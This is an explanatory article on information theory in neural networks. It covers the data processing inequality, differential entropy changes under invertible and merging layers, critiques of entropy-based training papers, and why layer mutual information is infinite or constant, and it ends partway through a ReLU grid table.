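# Can entropy increase through the layers of a deterministic neural network?

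## What does the data processing inequality say about a deterministic layer?

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers (the activations) from the layer before it, combines them using weights set in training, and passes on a new list. The weights stay fixed after training, so a layer without added noise is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. In information theory, the entropy of a quantity is the uncertainty in it, measured in bits. Processing a signal can preserve or lose information that the signal carries about its source, but cannot add any. This is the data processing inequality, one of the basic theorems of information theory.

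The data processing inequality implies that entropy cannot rise from one layer to the next if the input is discrete and the layers are deterministic.

Published measurements nevertheless show entropy rising between some layers. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, computed an entropy for every layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was high at the first layer, dropped sharply, and then climbed to a peak around layer 27 of 32. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports entropy falling into the middle layers and rising again toward the output. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, ran 262,144 text samples through Llama 3.2-1B and estimated that deeper layers carry more information than shallow ones at the same position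 in the text.

None of these results contradicts the theorem, because none measures the quantity it describes. The first two measures track how evenly a set of activation vectors spreads over different directions. Cho and colleagues looked at one token position at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is only part of the layer.

### Where the randomness comes from

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance. In a deterministic network, the only source of chance is the choice of input. We draw an input $X$ at random, say a prompt from a large collection, and the network turns it into activations $T = f(X)$. Here $T$ is the layer state, which is all the activations at one depth taken together, including every token position and every skip connection (a path that carries activations around one or more layers) that crosses that depth.

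The weights are constants in this accounting, so they have zero entropy, however much data went into choosing them. A trained model still seems to apply what it learned from that data to each prompt. The blogger lydianottingham argues that information enters through the choice of processing function, and correctly notes that the usual equations leave out the data behind that choice. If someone drew the weights at random along with the input, $T$ would be a function of both and could have more entropy than $X$ alone, though never more than $X$ and the weights have jointly.

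For a discrete variable with probabilities $p(x)$, entropy is

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

An outcome with probability 1/8 carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of surprise, and entropy is the average surprise. *Some Information Theory* (McAllester, 2023) gives the example of a uniform choice among 256 values, which has an entropy of 8 bits, or one byte. Entropy also determines how compactly the value of a random variable $X$ can be recorded in binary. By Shannon's source coding theorem, the best code in which no codeword begins another needs at least $H(X)$ bits on average, and at most one bit more.

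The formula for $H$ uses only the probabilities of the values. Multiplying every activation by a thousand therefore leaves $H$ unchanged, as does any other relabelling that keeps distinct values distinct.

Conditional entropy, $H(X \mid T)$, is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $T$, averaged over the values of $T$. Learning a particular value of $T$ can increase the uncertainty about $X$, but on average, knowing $T$ never does. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, $X$ is 1 if at least one of two fair coins shows heads, and 0 otherwise, so it has about 0.81 bits of entropy. If the first coin is tails, the uncertainty about $X$ rises to one bit, because $X$ then depends only on the second coin. If the first coin is heads, no uncertainty remains. The average is half a bit, which is below 0.81.

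Mutual information is the size of the average reduction:

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T) = H(T) - H(T \mid X).$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $T$ is the number of bits of information that each provides about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

### Why a function cannot raise entropy

The proof needs one more fact, the chain rule. The entropy of a pair equals the entropy of one member plus whatever uncertainty remains about the other: $H(A,B) = H(A) + H(B \mid A)$. A homework problem in Stanford's *EE276* (2026), an information theory course, applies this rule to the pair $(X, f(X))$ twice, starting once from each member:

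$$H(X, f(X)) = H(X) + H(f(X) \mid X) = H(X),$$

$$H(X, f(X)) = H(f(X)) + H(X \mid f(X)) \ge H(f(X)).$$

In the first line the term $H(f(X) \mid X)$ vanishes, because anyone who knows the input can work out the output. In the second line $H(X \mid f(X))$ cannot be negative. Both lines start from the same quantity, so $H(f(X)) \le H(X)$. Subtracting one from the other also gives the size of the loss:

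$$H(X) - H(f(X)) = H(X \mid f(X)).$$

The entropy lost in a deterministic layer equals the uncertainty that remains about its input once its output is known. The loss is zero if and only if $f$ is injective on the inputs with positive probability, meaning that no two of them share an output.

Khadivi, Tandon and Ramakrishnan (2016), in *Flow of Information in Feed-Forward Deep Neural Networks*, worked this out layer by layer for networks with finitely many activation patterns. Layer $n$ sorts the patterns that it receives into groups $S_1, S_2, \dots$, with one group for each pattern that it can put out. The drop in entropy is the average entropy inside the groups:

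$$H(T_{n-1}) - H(T_n) = \sum_j P(S_j)\,H(S_j).$$

A group with a single member adds nothing to the entropy loss. Suppose two inputs, each with probability 0.001, map to the same output. Their group has probability 0.002 and an internal entropy of 1 bit, so this collision reduces the entropy by 0.002 bits. A layer can have many such rare collisions before its entropy falls noticeably.

The formula does not depend on the number of neurons. A wider layer can represent more patterns, but a fixed function maps each input pattern to only one output pattern, so the extra patterns never occur.

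All of this holds for discrete entropy. The same bound fails for differential entropy, the analogue for continuous densities, although *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations (2020)* asserts it.

### The inequality for a stack of layers

The bound above compares a variable with a function of itself. The data processing inequality adds a third variable, the source that the information is about.

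Three variables form a Markov chain, $X \to T \to Z$, if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $T$. Someone who already knows $T$ then learns nothing more about $Z$ from being told $X$. A layer that computes $Z = g(T)$ from the state before it satisfies this automatically. The inequality is

$$X \to T \to Z \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(X;Z) \le I(X;T).$$

The proof has the same shape as the last one. Mutual information has its own chain rule, and expanding the information that $T$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $X$ in two orders gives

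$$I(X;T) + I(X;Z \mid T) = I(X;Z) + I(X;T \mid Z).$$

The conditional term $I(X;Z \mid T)$ is the information $Z$ adds about $X$ once $T$ is known, which is zero in a Markov chain. The other conditional term, $I(X;T \mid Z)$, cannot be negative, so $I(X;T) \ge I(X;Z)$. The difference between the two sides is $I(X;T \mid Z)$, the information $T$ adds about $X$ once $Z$ is known.

The argument also holds for layers that add noise, provided that the noise depends on $X$ only through $T$. Noise usually makes the limit tighter. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a channel that flips a bit with probability $\delta$ passes on at most $(1-2\delta)^2$ of the information its input carried about an earlier source, which is 64% when $\delta = 0.1$. A deterministic layer need not lose any of this information.

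The argument requires the Markov chain $X \to T \to Z$. If $Z$ also depends on $X$ through a route that bypasses $T$, the term $I(X;Z \mid T)$ may be nonzero and the conclusion no longer follows. This is why the layer state is defined to include skip connections and all token positions.

For a whole network the chain is $Y \to X \to T_1 \to T_2 \to \dots \to T_m$, where $Y$ is a label, such as the name of the object in a photograph. The label comes first because the network receives the photograph and never the label itself. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reads two orderings off this chain, which hold for every layer $n$ and the layer after it:

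$$I(X;T_{n+1}) \le I(X;T_n),$$

$$I(Y;T_{n+1}) \le I(Y;T_n).$$

$Y$ can be anything the network has access to only through $X$, such as a dataset label, the topic of a prompt, the mood of its writer or tomorrow's weather. No layer state holds more information about any of these than the prompt did.

Both orderings compare the layers of one network at one point in training. Training changes the function the network computes, so a given layer's information about the label can increase from one epoch to the next. Geiger calls this the fitting phase. It is compatible with the inequality, which does not compare a layer with its own earlier versions.

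### Entropy, input information and label information

For a discrete, deterministic layer, the entropy of the state and its information about the input are the same number. Since $X$ fixes $T$, the term $H(T \mid X)$ is zero, and

$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid X) = H(T).$$

The identity $I(X;T) = H(T)$ probably explains why people discussing neural networks so often use "entropy" and "information" interchangeably, but it depends on the layer being deterministic. Suppose a layer copies its input and attaches the result of a fair coin toss. $H(T)$ goes up by one bit while $I(X;T)$ stays the same, because the toss is independent of the input. A noisy layer can therefore raise entropy without violating the data processing inequality.

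Even in the deterministic case, the label information $I(Y;T)$ is a separate quantity from $I(X;T)$. It can never exceed $I(X;T)$, and it can be far smaller, since most of what distinguishes one photograph of a dog from another is irrelevant to the label "dog". A layer can therefore discard a great deal of entropy without losing information about the label. Statisticians call $T$ a sufficient statistic for $Y$ when $I(Y;T) = I(Y;X)$, which means that $T$ keeps all the information $X$ contains about $Y$.

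The information bottleneck theory of deep learning builds on this difference. It holds that a good representation keeps $I(Y;T)$ high while making $I(X;T)$ small, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020). *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), which popularized plotting the two quantities against each other during training, identifies two properties of mutual information as important for networks. The first is the data processing inequality, and the second is that invertible transformations leave mutual information unchanged. Because of the second property, mutual information does not measure how easily a later layer can use what it receives.

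### An example with four inputs

Let $X$ take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and let the label $Y$ be its sign. Then $H(X) = 2$ bits. Since $X$ determines $Y$, and the two signs are equally likely, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) = 1$ bit. Three possible layers affect these two quantities differently.

| Layer | Outputs, with probabilities | $H(T) = I(X;T)$ | $I(Y;T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible, $3X + 1$ | −5, −2, 4, 7 (1/4 each) | 2 bits | 1 bit |
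| ReLU, $\max(0, X)$ | 0 (1/2), 1 (1/4), 2 (1/4) | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Squaring, $X^2$ | 1 (1/2), 4 (1/2) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The invertible layer only spreads the values further apart. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, merges −2 and −1. That group has probability 1/2 and an internal entropy of 1 bit, so the formula of Khadivi and colleagues gives a loss of half a bit. The lost information distinguished −2 from −1, which doesn't help determine the sign. An output of 0 still means negative and anything else means positive, so ReLU's output is a sufficient statistic for $Y$.

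Squaring merges −2 with 2 and −1 with 1. Each group has probability 1/2 and an internal entropy of 1 bit, so squaring loses 1 bit. This time the lost bit is the input's sign, which is the one that mattered. Someone who sees a 4 knows the input's magnitude but not its sign.

Real layers have many units, and one unit may keep information that another loses. If we add a second ReLU unit that computes $\max(0, -X)$, the four inputs give the pairs (0, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0). These are all different, so the layer's joint entropy is 2 bits, the same as the input's. Each unit alone has 1.5 bits. Adding their separate entropies would give 3 bits, more than the input's entropy, because the sum counts their shared information twice.

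The order of the layers also matters. If the single ReLU unit comes first and squaring second, the final outputs are 0, 1 and 4. Squaring is injective on the ReLU's outputs, so it loses no information, and the final state has 1.5 bits of entropy and still determines the input's sign. If squaring comes first, its output has 1 bit of entropy and carries no information about the sign, so no later layer that works only from that output can recover it.

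## Why can differential entropy rise when no information is added?

The inputs in the last example were discrete. Researchers more often treat activations as real numbers that can take any value in a range. Every single value then has probability zero, so the discrete formula no longer works. The usual substitute is based on a probability density $p(x)$, the probability per unit of length (or area, or volume) near $x$. Differential entropy is

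$$h(X) = -\int p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)\,dx.$$

If $X$ is uniform over an interval of width $a$, its density is $1/a$ and $h(X) = \log_2 a$. A width of 4 gives 2 bits, a width of 1 gives 0 bits, and a width of 1/2 gives −1 bit. Claude Shannon defined differential entropy in his 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* and pointed out that it can be negative. A uniform distribution over one unit of volume has zero differential entropy, so the zero point depends on the arbitrary choice of unit. A random length therefore has about 10 bits more differential entropy when measured in millimetres than in metres.

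Shannon described discrete entropy as an absolute measure of randomness, and differential entropy $h$ as relative to the coordinate system. A neural network layer changes the coordinates, and that change alone can make $h$ rise.

### Stretching and squeezing

Suppose a layer $f$ is smooth and invertible, with as many outputs as inputs. Let $J(x)$ be its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ expands or contracts small volumes near $x$, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains. Moving a small region does not change the probability inside it. If the region becomes six times larger, its density must become six times lower:

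$$p_T(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|\det J(x)|}.$$

Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides and averaging over $X$ gives the change-of-variables rule:

$$h(f(X)) = h(X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 |\det J(X)|\big].$$

For a linear layer, $J$ is the weight matrix. The matrix diag(2, 3) doubles the first coordinate and triples the second, so it multiplies every area by 6 and adds $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits to $h$. If the input is uniform on the unit square, $h$ rises from 0 to 2.58 bits. Yet the layer is injective, and dividing the coordinates by 2 and 3 recovers the input exactly. A following layer that does this division lowers $h$ by the same 2.58 bits. Rotations and added constants leave $h$ unchanged.

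The effect grows with the number of units, so doubling every activation in a layer of 4,096 units adds 4,096 bits. Ghosh and Motani (2023), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensional Entropy*, conclude that scaling can raise differential entropy by any amount, unlike discrete entropy. They add that normalizing the variance at each layer does not solve the problem, because other distortions can change $h$ while keeping the variance fixed.

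The activation function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, lowers $h$ instead. Its slope is 1 at zero and smaller everywhere else, so the logarithm in the rule is never positive. For $X$ uniform on [−1, 1], $h$ falls from 1 bit to about 0.56. Near $x = 3$, tanh shrinks distances about a hundredfold, so $h$ falls much further for larger inputs. But tanh is invertible, so in exact arithmetic it loses no information.

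An invertible layer preserves information about a label even when it changes the differential entropy. For a label $Y$ and a representation $T$, $I(Y;T) = h(T) - h(T \mid Y)$, where the second term is the average differential entropy within each class. An invertible layer shifts both terms by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. For example, let $X$ be uniform on [0, 1] and let the label record whether $X$ exceeds 1/2. Then $h(X) = 0$ and $h(X \mid Y) = -1$, so $X$ carries 1 bit about the label. For $4X$ the two entropies are 2 and 1, and the difference is still 1 bit. For this reason, TU Berlin's course notes *Differential Entropy* treat mutual information as the fundamental quantity for continuous variables.

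### Where the extra bits come from

Differential entropy has a direct link to discrete entropy. Divide the line into cells of width $D$ and record only which cell $X$ falls into. The cell near $x$ has probability of about $p(x)D$, so its surprise is about $-\log_2 p(x) - \log_2 D$. Averaging gives

$$H(X \text{ on the grid}) \approx h(X) - \log_2 D.$$

TU Berlin's *Connections Between Discrete and Continuous Entropy* states as a theorem that the approximation becomes exact as $D$ shrinks to zero. In an example from the notes, a variable is uniform between 0 and 1/2 and the grid step is 1/8. Then $h = -1$ and $-\log_2 D = 3$, so the formula gives 2 bits, the correct entropy for four equally likely cells. With $n$ coordinates, the second term becomes $-n\log_2 D$.

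Suppose $X$ is uniform on [0, 1] and a layer multiplies it by 4. Differential entropy rises from 0 to 2 bits. On a grid of step 1/256, $X$ falls into one of 256 equally likely cells, which takes 8 bits to record. $4X$ ranges over an interval four times as long, so on the same grid it falls into one of 1,024 equally likely cells, which takes 10 bits.

The two extra bits were in $X$ all along. Suppose $X$ begins 0.1011001011 in binary. The grid keeps eight digits after the point, so it records $X$ as 0.10110010. Multiplying by 4 moves the point two places to the right, so the same grid now records 10.11001011, which includes the ninth and tenth digits of $X$ that it dropped before.

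If the computer had stored $X$ to only 8 bits from the start, there would be no ninth or tenth digit to uncover. Both $X$ and $4X$ would have 256 possible values. The values of $4X$ would be 1/64 apart, so three out of every four cells would be empty.

| Variable | $h$, continuous $X$ | $H$ on a grid of 1/256, continuous $X$ | $H$ if $X$ was stored to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X/4$ | −2 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits |
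| $X$ | 0 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| $4X$ | 2 bits | 10 bits | 8 bits |

The last column assumes that the computer can hold each result exactly. It is the only column that obeys the bound on discrete entropy from layer to layer. The bound does not apply to the middle column, because the gridded $4X$ is not a function of the gridded $X$. Binned measurements of real networks have the same problem, since a layer's binned output is generally not a function of its binned input.

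### Layers that merge inputs

The change-of-variables rule requires an invertible layer. Geiger and Kubin (2013), in *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems*, extended it to functions that are invertible only piece by piece, such as $|x|$, which is invertible on the negative numbers and on the positive numbers separately. For a function $g$ of one variable with output $T = g(X)$, the information lost is

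$$H(X \mid T) = h(X) - h(T) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 |g'(X)|\big].$$

With several variables, $|\det J|$ replaces the slope $|g'|$.

The formula follows from asking which input produced a given output $t$. Each candidate $x_i$ contributes $p_X(x_i)/|g'(x_i)|$ to the output's density, and its probability of being the true input is its share of the total:

$$P(x_i \mid t) = \frac{p_X(x_i)}{|g'(x_i)|\;p_T(t)}.$$

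The average of $-\log_2$ of this probability is the remaining uncertainty, and the three factors yield the three terms of the formula.

For $|x|$, take $X$ uniform on [−1, 1], so that $h(X) = 1$ bit. The output is uniform on [0, 1], with $h(T) = 0$. The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere, so the last term is zero and the loss is 1 bit, which is the sign of the input. *Information Loss in Static Nonlinearities* (Geiger, Feldbauer and Kubin, 2011) proves that $|x|$ loses exactly one bit for any density symmetric around zero.

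They also showed that the loss always equals the uncertainty about which piece the input came from. This can be less than one bit even when two equally likely pieces overlap completely. In one example, the input is again uniform on [−1, 1], and the function squares negative inputs but leaves positive ones alone. Squaring crowds the negative inputs toward zero, so a small output probably came from a negative input. The output therefore partly reveals the sign, which reduces the loss to about 0.92 bits.

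Rearranging the formula separates the two effects:

$$h(T) = h(X) + \text{stretching} - \text{information lost}.$$

Differential entropy rises while information is lost when stretching adds more entropy than merging inputs removes. For example, if $X$ is uniform on [−1, 1], applying $8|x|$ raises the differential entropy from 1 bit to 3, even though the sign of $X$ is lost. Stretching by a factor of 8 adds 3 bits, and merging $x$ with $-x$ removes 1.

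The losses in a stack of layers add up, as both papers prove, while differential entropy can go up or down at any layer.

### Layers for which differential entropy does not exist

ReLU is one reason most real networks violate the assumptions behind these formulas. For $X$ uniform on [−1, 1], ReLU outputs exactly 0 half of the time. No ordinary density can put probability 1/2 on a single point, so the output's $h$ is undefined, or minus infinity by some conventions. Geiger and Kubin prove that the information loss is infinite whenever a continuous input produces an output that has positive probability at a single point. Here the loss is infinite because ReLU discards all of the infinitely many digits of a negative input. The information it transmits is also infinite, because it leaves positive inputs unchanged.

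For such cases Geiger and Kubin define a relative loss, the fraction of the input's grid entropy that remains uncertain once the output is known, as the grid becomes ever finer. For this ReLU the fraction is one half. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, is invertible and loses no information, but it still lowers $h$ from 1 bit to about −2.3 bits.

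Widening a layer also complicates differential entropy. If a layer turns one number $x$ into the pair $(x, x)$, all its outputs lie on a diagonal line in the plane. A line has no area, so the pair has no density in the plane. We can measure density along the line instead, but the diagonal is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the interval of $x$ values, so by this measure copying a number adds half a bit. *Bias-corrected estimator for intrinsic dimension and differential entropy* (2020) describes the same approach for lower-dimensional surfaces, and notes that one must first know the surface's local dimension. For the hidden layers of a large network, researchers have to estimate that dimension.

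Normalization can confine the activations to fewer dimensions even when the number of units stays the same. Subtracting the mean from $d$ activations makes them sum to zero, which leaves $d-1$ free directions. *IBNorm* (2025) applies the change-of-variables rule to a step of this kind. It writes the Jacobian as a product that includes the mean-subtracting matrix, and concludes from a bound on the determinant that the step does not increase differential entropy. But that matrix has rank $d-1$, so the determinant is zero. The step is not invertible and its output has no density, so the rule does not apply.

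A language model has finitely many possible prompts up to any given length, and a deterministic network maps each one to a single point in activation space. The activations therefore have a discrete entropy but no density, however precisely they are computed. A researcher can still fit a smooth density to a sample of activations and compute $h$ from it, but the result depends on the smoothing.

### Reading the Jacobian term as information

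In an online discussion in January 2025, one participant argued that adding layers to a reversible network changes nothing that information theory measures, because no layer merges any inputs. Another replied that, by the change-of-variables rule, differential entropy changes even under a reversible map, and that features become less usable when a layer squeezes them together. The first participant conceded the point.

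The concession was unnecessary because the original argument was about what the layers preserve. A reversible network preserves the amount of information about any label, even though differential entropy changes.

The remark about usability is partly right. If noise or rounding of a fixed size follows a layer, it degrades squeezed features more than stretched ones. In the table above, $X/4$ keeps only 6 bits on a grid where $X$ keeps 8. But the Jacobian determinant is a poor measure of this effect, because it combines all directions into one number. The layer diag(4, 1/4) has determinant 1, but on the grid of step 1/256, the first feature gains two bits and the second loses two. If only the second feature matters for the task, the layer has made the representation worse while leaving $h$ unchanged. Without noise or rounding, a later layer can undo the squeezing by multiplying by 4.

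Published papers interpret the same term in opposite ways. *The Condition Number as a Scale-Invariant Proxy for Information Encoding* (2025) takes a fall in the differential entropy of a linear unit's output as a sign that the unit is encoding knowledge. *Maximizing Incremental Information Entropy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) favours a rise, presenting a network block that expands volumes and identifying the average of $\log|\det J|$ with the block's gain in differential entropy. A change in $h$ is not by itself evidence of learning. Halving all the weights of a linear layer with ten outputs lowers $h$ by 10 bits and doubling them raises it by 10 bits, but neither changes how much the output determines about the input.

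### Entropy changes computed from the weights

In *Entropy-Based Guidance of Deep Neural Networks for Accelerated Convergence and Improved Performance*, Meni, White and colleagues (2023) used the Jacobian term to guide training. Because the entropy of a layer with thousands of units is very hard to estimate, they proposed computing only the change in differential entropy from one layer to the next. For an invertible linear layer, this change is the logarithm of $|\det W|$, which requires no data to compute. They use natural logarithms, so the change is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

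Most weight matrices are not square and so have no determinant. The paper's solution is to add rows or columns until the matrix is square. One of its examples is a layer with five inputs and three outputs. Two extra rows copy the fourth and fifth inputs straight to the output. The determinant of the enlarged matrix then equals that of the weights on the first three inputs:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 9 \\ 1 & 5 & -1 \\ 0 & 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = 18.$$

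The entropy change is therefore $\ln 18 = 2.89$ nats.

That result is correct for the enlarged layer, but the real layer does not pass on those two inputs. The result also depends on the order of the inputs. If the last three are listed first, the determinant becomes 187 in absolute value and the change 5.23 nats, although the network computes the same thing. The true differential entropy of the three outputs depends on how the five inputs vary together, so it cannot be calculated from the weights alone.

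A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The paper finds that, after similar padding, the entropy change is the number of positions times $\ln|c_{11}|$, where $c_{11}$ is the filter's top-left weight. The other weights have no effect on the change. In the paper's example, a filter with three rows and two columns fits into a 4-by-4 image at six positions. Its top-left weight is 2, so the change is $6 \ln 2 = 4.16$ nats. This result again depends on the padding, which copies pixels from the right and bottom edges of the image. If the padding copied pixels from the left and top edges instead, the bottom-right weight would determine the change. That weight is 1, so the change would be zero.

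Meni and colleagues then applied the formula to VGG16, an image classifier. In the trained network, entropy fell by about 2.2 per filter in the first layer and about 5.5 in late layers, which they interpreted as early preservation followed by later reduction. These numbers appear to be averages of $\ln|c_{11}|$ that omit the factor for positions. Including it would make them far larger. If so, they measure only the typical size of a corner weight, about 0.11 in the first layer and 0.004 in the late ones.

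The paper also adds a term to the training objective that penalizes small determinants or small corner weights. It tests the dense version on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, using the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The larger models trained for more than 40 epochs (passes through the data) without the penalty and stopped after 8 to 10 with it, but the stronger penalties left a reconstruction error near 0.010 instead of 0.003. The penalty's link to entropy is weak here too. For an autoencoder that compresses 784 pixels to 20 numbers, the square part of the first weight matrix covers only the first 20 pixels, which lie in the top row of the image and are nearly always blank in MNIST.

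For image classification, the paper reports that a network with the penalty had the best validation accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons. Each comparison set one network without the penalty against six with different strengths of it, so one of the six would be expected to win about 15 times out of 18 even if the penalty had no effect. The experiments on smaller classifiers are better evidence because they repeated each setting ten times. With the penalty on the first layer, validation accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points, though the paper again reports the gain at the best strength. Applying the penalty equally to all layers brought no significant gain. The penalty may well help training by keeping certain weights away from zero, but that would not make it a measure of how much information the layers preserve.

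### Where the Jacobian term is exact

Normalizing flows use the change-of-variables rule correctly. A normalizing flow is a generative model that learns an invertible map $f$ from data, such as images, to a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. Input and output have the same number of dimensions, and the design keeps the determinant easy to compute. The model can therefore assign an exact density to any data point:

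$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(f(x)) + \log|\det J(x)|,$$

where $p_0$ is the Gaussian density. With several blocks in a row, their log-determinants add up, as in *NF-VLA* (2026), a recent flow model.

Training raises this density on the data. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024), that means minimizing

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x)\|^2 - \ln|\det J(x)|.$$

The first term pulls every output toward zero, and the second keeps the model from collapsing nearby inputs together. In one dimension, suppose the data have mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and the model is $f(x) = ax$ with positive $a$. The average is then smallest at $a = 1/s$, which gives the output a standard deviation of 1. Stretching further would improve the second term but worsen the first by more. The Jacobian term only converts a density in the output's coordinates into one in the data's coordinates, so it does not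 reward stretching in itself.

Digital images are discrete, so flow models first have to make them continuous. *Jet* (2024) adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel value, which is a whole number from 0 to 255. This spreads the probability of each possible image evenly over a cube of volume 1. The differential entropy of the noisy image exactly equals the discrete entropy of the original until a layer stretches or squeezes the noisy image. The method is less natural for categories because placing them on a number line gives them an order they may not have, as *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* (2026) points out.

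## Why is the mutual information between input and layer infinite or constant?

Mutual information has an advantage over differential entropy as a measure, because stretching a layer's activations $T$ doesn't change their mutual information with the input, $I(X;T)$. In a deterministic network, however, $I(X;T)$ takes the same value for almost every setting of the weights.

Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite for continuous inputs. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that it equals $H(X)$, the entropy of the input, when the input has finitely many possible values. Both results hold at every layer, however narrow.

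These results concern layers in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous activations, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The activation function must either have a positive slope everywhere, like tanh, or be bi-Lipschitz, meaning it never stretches or shrinks distances by more than some fixed factor. A leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 for negative inputs is bi-Lipschitz because it never stretches distances and shrinks them at most a hundredfold. "Almost every" means that the exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, so weights drawn from a Gaussian have zero probability of being exceptions.

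### Finitely many inputs

For images with two pixels, each 0 or 1, a single unit that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has four possible sums: 0, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_1 + w_2$. Two of these sums are equal only if $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = 0$, $w_1 = w_2$ or $w_1 = -w_2$. Each condition defines a line in the plane of possible weights, and a line has no area. Any other pair of weights gives the four images different sums, which remain different after tanh.

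The general proof is the same. A unit with weights $w$ gives two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ the same sum only if

$$w \cdot (x - x') = 0.$$

The weights that satisfy this equation form a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space of weights, so they have zero volume. With $n$ inputs there are $n(n-1)/2$ such surfaces, one for each pair of inputs, and the union of finitely many sets of zero volume also has zero volume. A single unit therefore separates all the inputs for almost every $w$. The next layer receives $n$ different points, so the same argument applies to it. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei, 2019) gives the geometric version of this result, that projecting finitely many distinct points into a random lower-dimensional space has probability zero of merging any two.

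*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* used 4,096 equally likely inputs and a tanh network whose narrowest hidden layer had three units. Almost every choice of weights gives each input a different activation vector at every hidden layer, so $I(X;T)$ is $\log_2 4096 = 12$ bits at each of these layers before, during and after training. The published values rose and fell during training, which Goldfeld and colleagues attribute to the estimation method.

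The differences that separate inputs can be extremely small. If all four two-pixel images are equally likely, the weights (1, 1.001) give $I(X;T) = 2$ bits, although two of the sums differ by only 0.001. With weights (1, 1), those two images have the same sum and $I(X;T)$ drops to 1.5 bits. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe such networks as encoding the input in arbitrarily fine variations of the activations.

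Training does not draw weights at random, so a trained network could in principle be an exception. Pruning makes an exception more likely because it sets some weights to exactly zero. With $w_2 = 0$, the unit's output doesn't depend on the second pixel, and $I(X;T)$ falls to 1 bit.

### Continuous inputs

The proof for continuous inputs builds on the proof for finitely many inputs. Two inputs drawn independently from a continuous distribution differ with probability 1, and only a zero-volume set of weights gives two different inputs the same activations. So for almost every fixed setting of the weights, two independent inputs produce different activations with probability 1. This means no activation pattern can have a positive probability $p$, because both inputs would then produce it with probability $p^2$.

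Suppose we divide the space of activations into cells, and the most probable cell has probability $q$. Every cell then has a surprise of at least $\log_2(1/q)$, so the entropy of the cell number is also at least $\log_2(1/q)$. This entropy is at least 10 bits if no cell has a probability above 1/1,024, and at least 20 bits if none has a probability above about one in a million. As the cells shrink, $q$ approaches zero because no single point has positive probability, so the entropy grows without limit.

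The cell number is a function of $T$, and $T$ is a function of $X$. By the data processing inequality,

$$I(X;T) \ge I(X;\text{cell}) = H(\text{cell}).$$

$I(X;T)$ is therefore at least as large as every one of these entropies, so it is infinite. Amjad and Geiger's theorem requires only part of the input's distribution to have a density, since that part alone contributes infinitely many bits.

### What the data processing inequality still says

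Both results are consistent with the data processing inequality, $I(X;T_1) \ge I(X;T_2) \ge \dots$, because the terms are all equal when there are finitely many inputs and all infinite when the inputs are continuous.

A layer can lose information about $X$ even when $I(X;T)$ is infinite. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy conclude that no information about $X$ is lost through the layers, which is right for finitely many inputs but wrong for continuous inputs and a narrowing network. Let $X = (X_1, X_2)$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and let the layer $T$ output only their sum. Infinitely many pairs share each sum, so knowing the sum leaves infinite uncertainty about the pair. $I(X;T)$ is still infinite because the sum has infinitely many digits.

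The layer's information about the label can still fall to zero. Suppose the label is whether $X_1$ is larger than $X_2$. The pair carries 1 bit about the label, but the sum carries none, because swapping the two numbers reverses the label without changing the sum.

A researcher who computes the same quantities from a dataset will miss this loss. In a sample of 1,000 such pairs, all the sums are different, so each sum identifies its pair and therefore its label. Treating the sample as the whole distribution gives $I(X;T) = \log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits and about 1 bit of label information, the same as for the original pairs. But the sum of a new pair would not help predict its label.

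### How much a ReLU loses

ReLU meets neither condition of the theorem, because it is flat for negative inputs. For $X$ uniform on [−1, 1], it both discards and keeps infinitely many bits, as explained in the previous section. Measuring the input and output on ever finer grids gives a more useful comparison. In the table, exact zero has its own grid cell.

| Grid step | Entropy of the input | Entropy of the ReLU output | Uncertainty about the input's cell, given the output |
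|---|---|---|---|
| $1/2^{8}$ | 9 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits |
| $1/2^{16}$ | 17 bits | 9 bits | 8 bits |
| $1/2^{32}$ | 33 bits | 17 bits | 16 bits |

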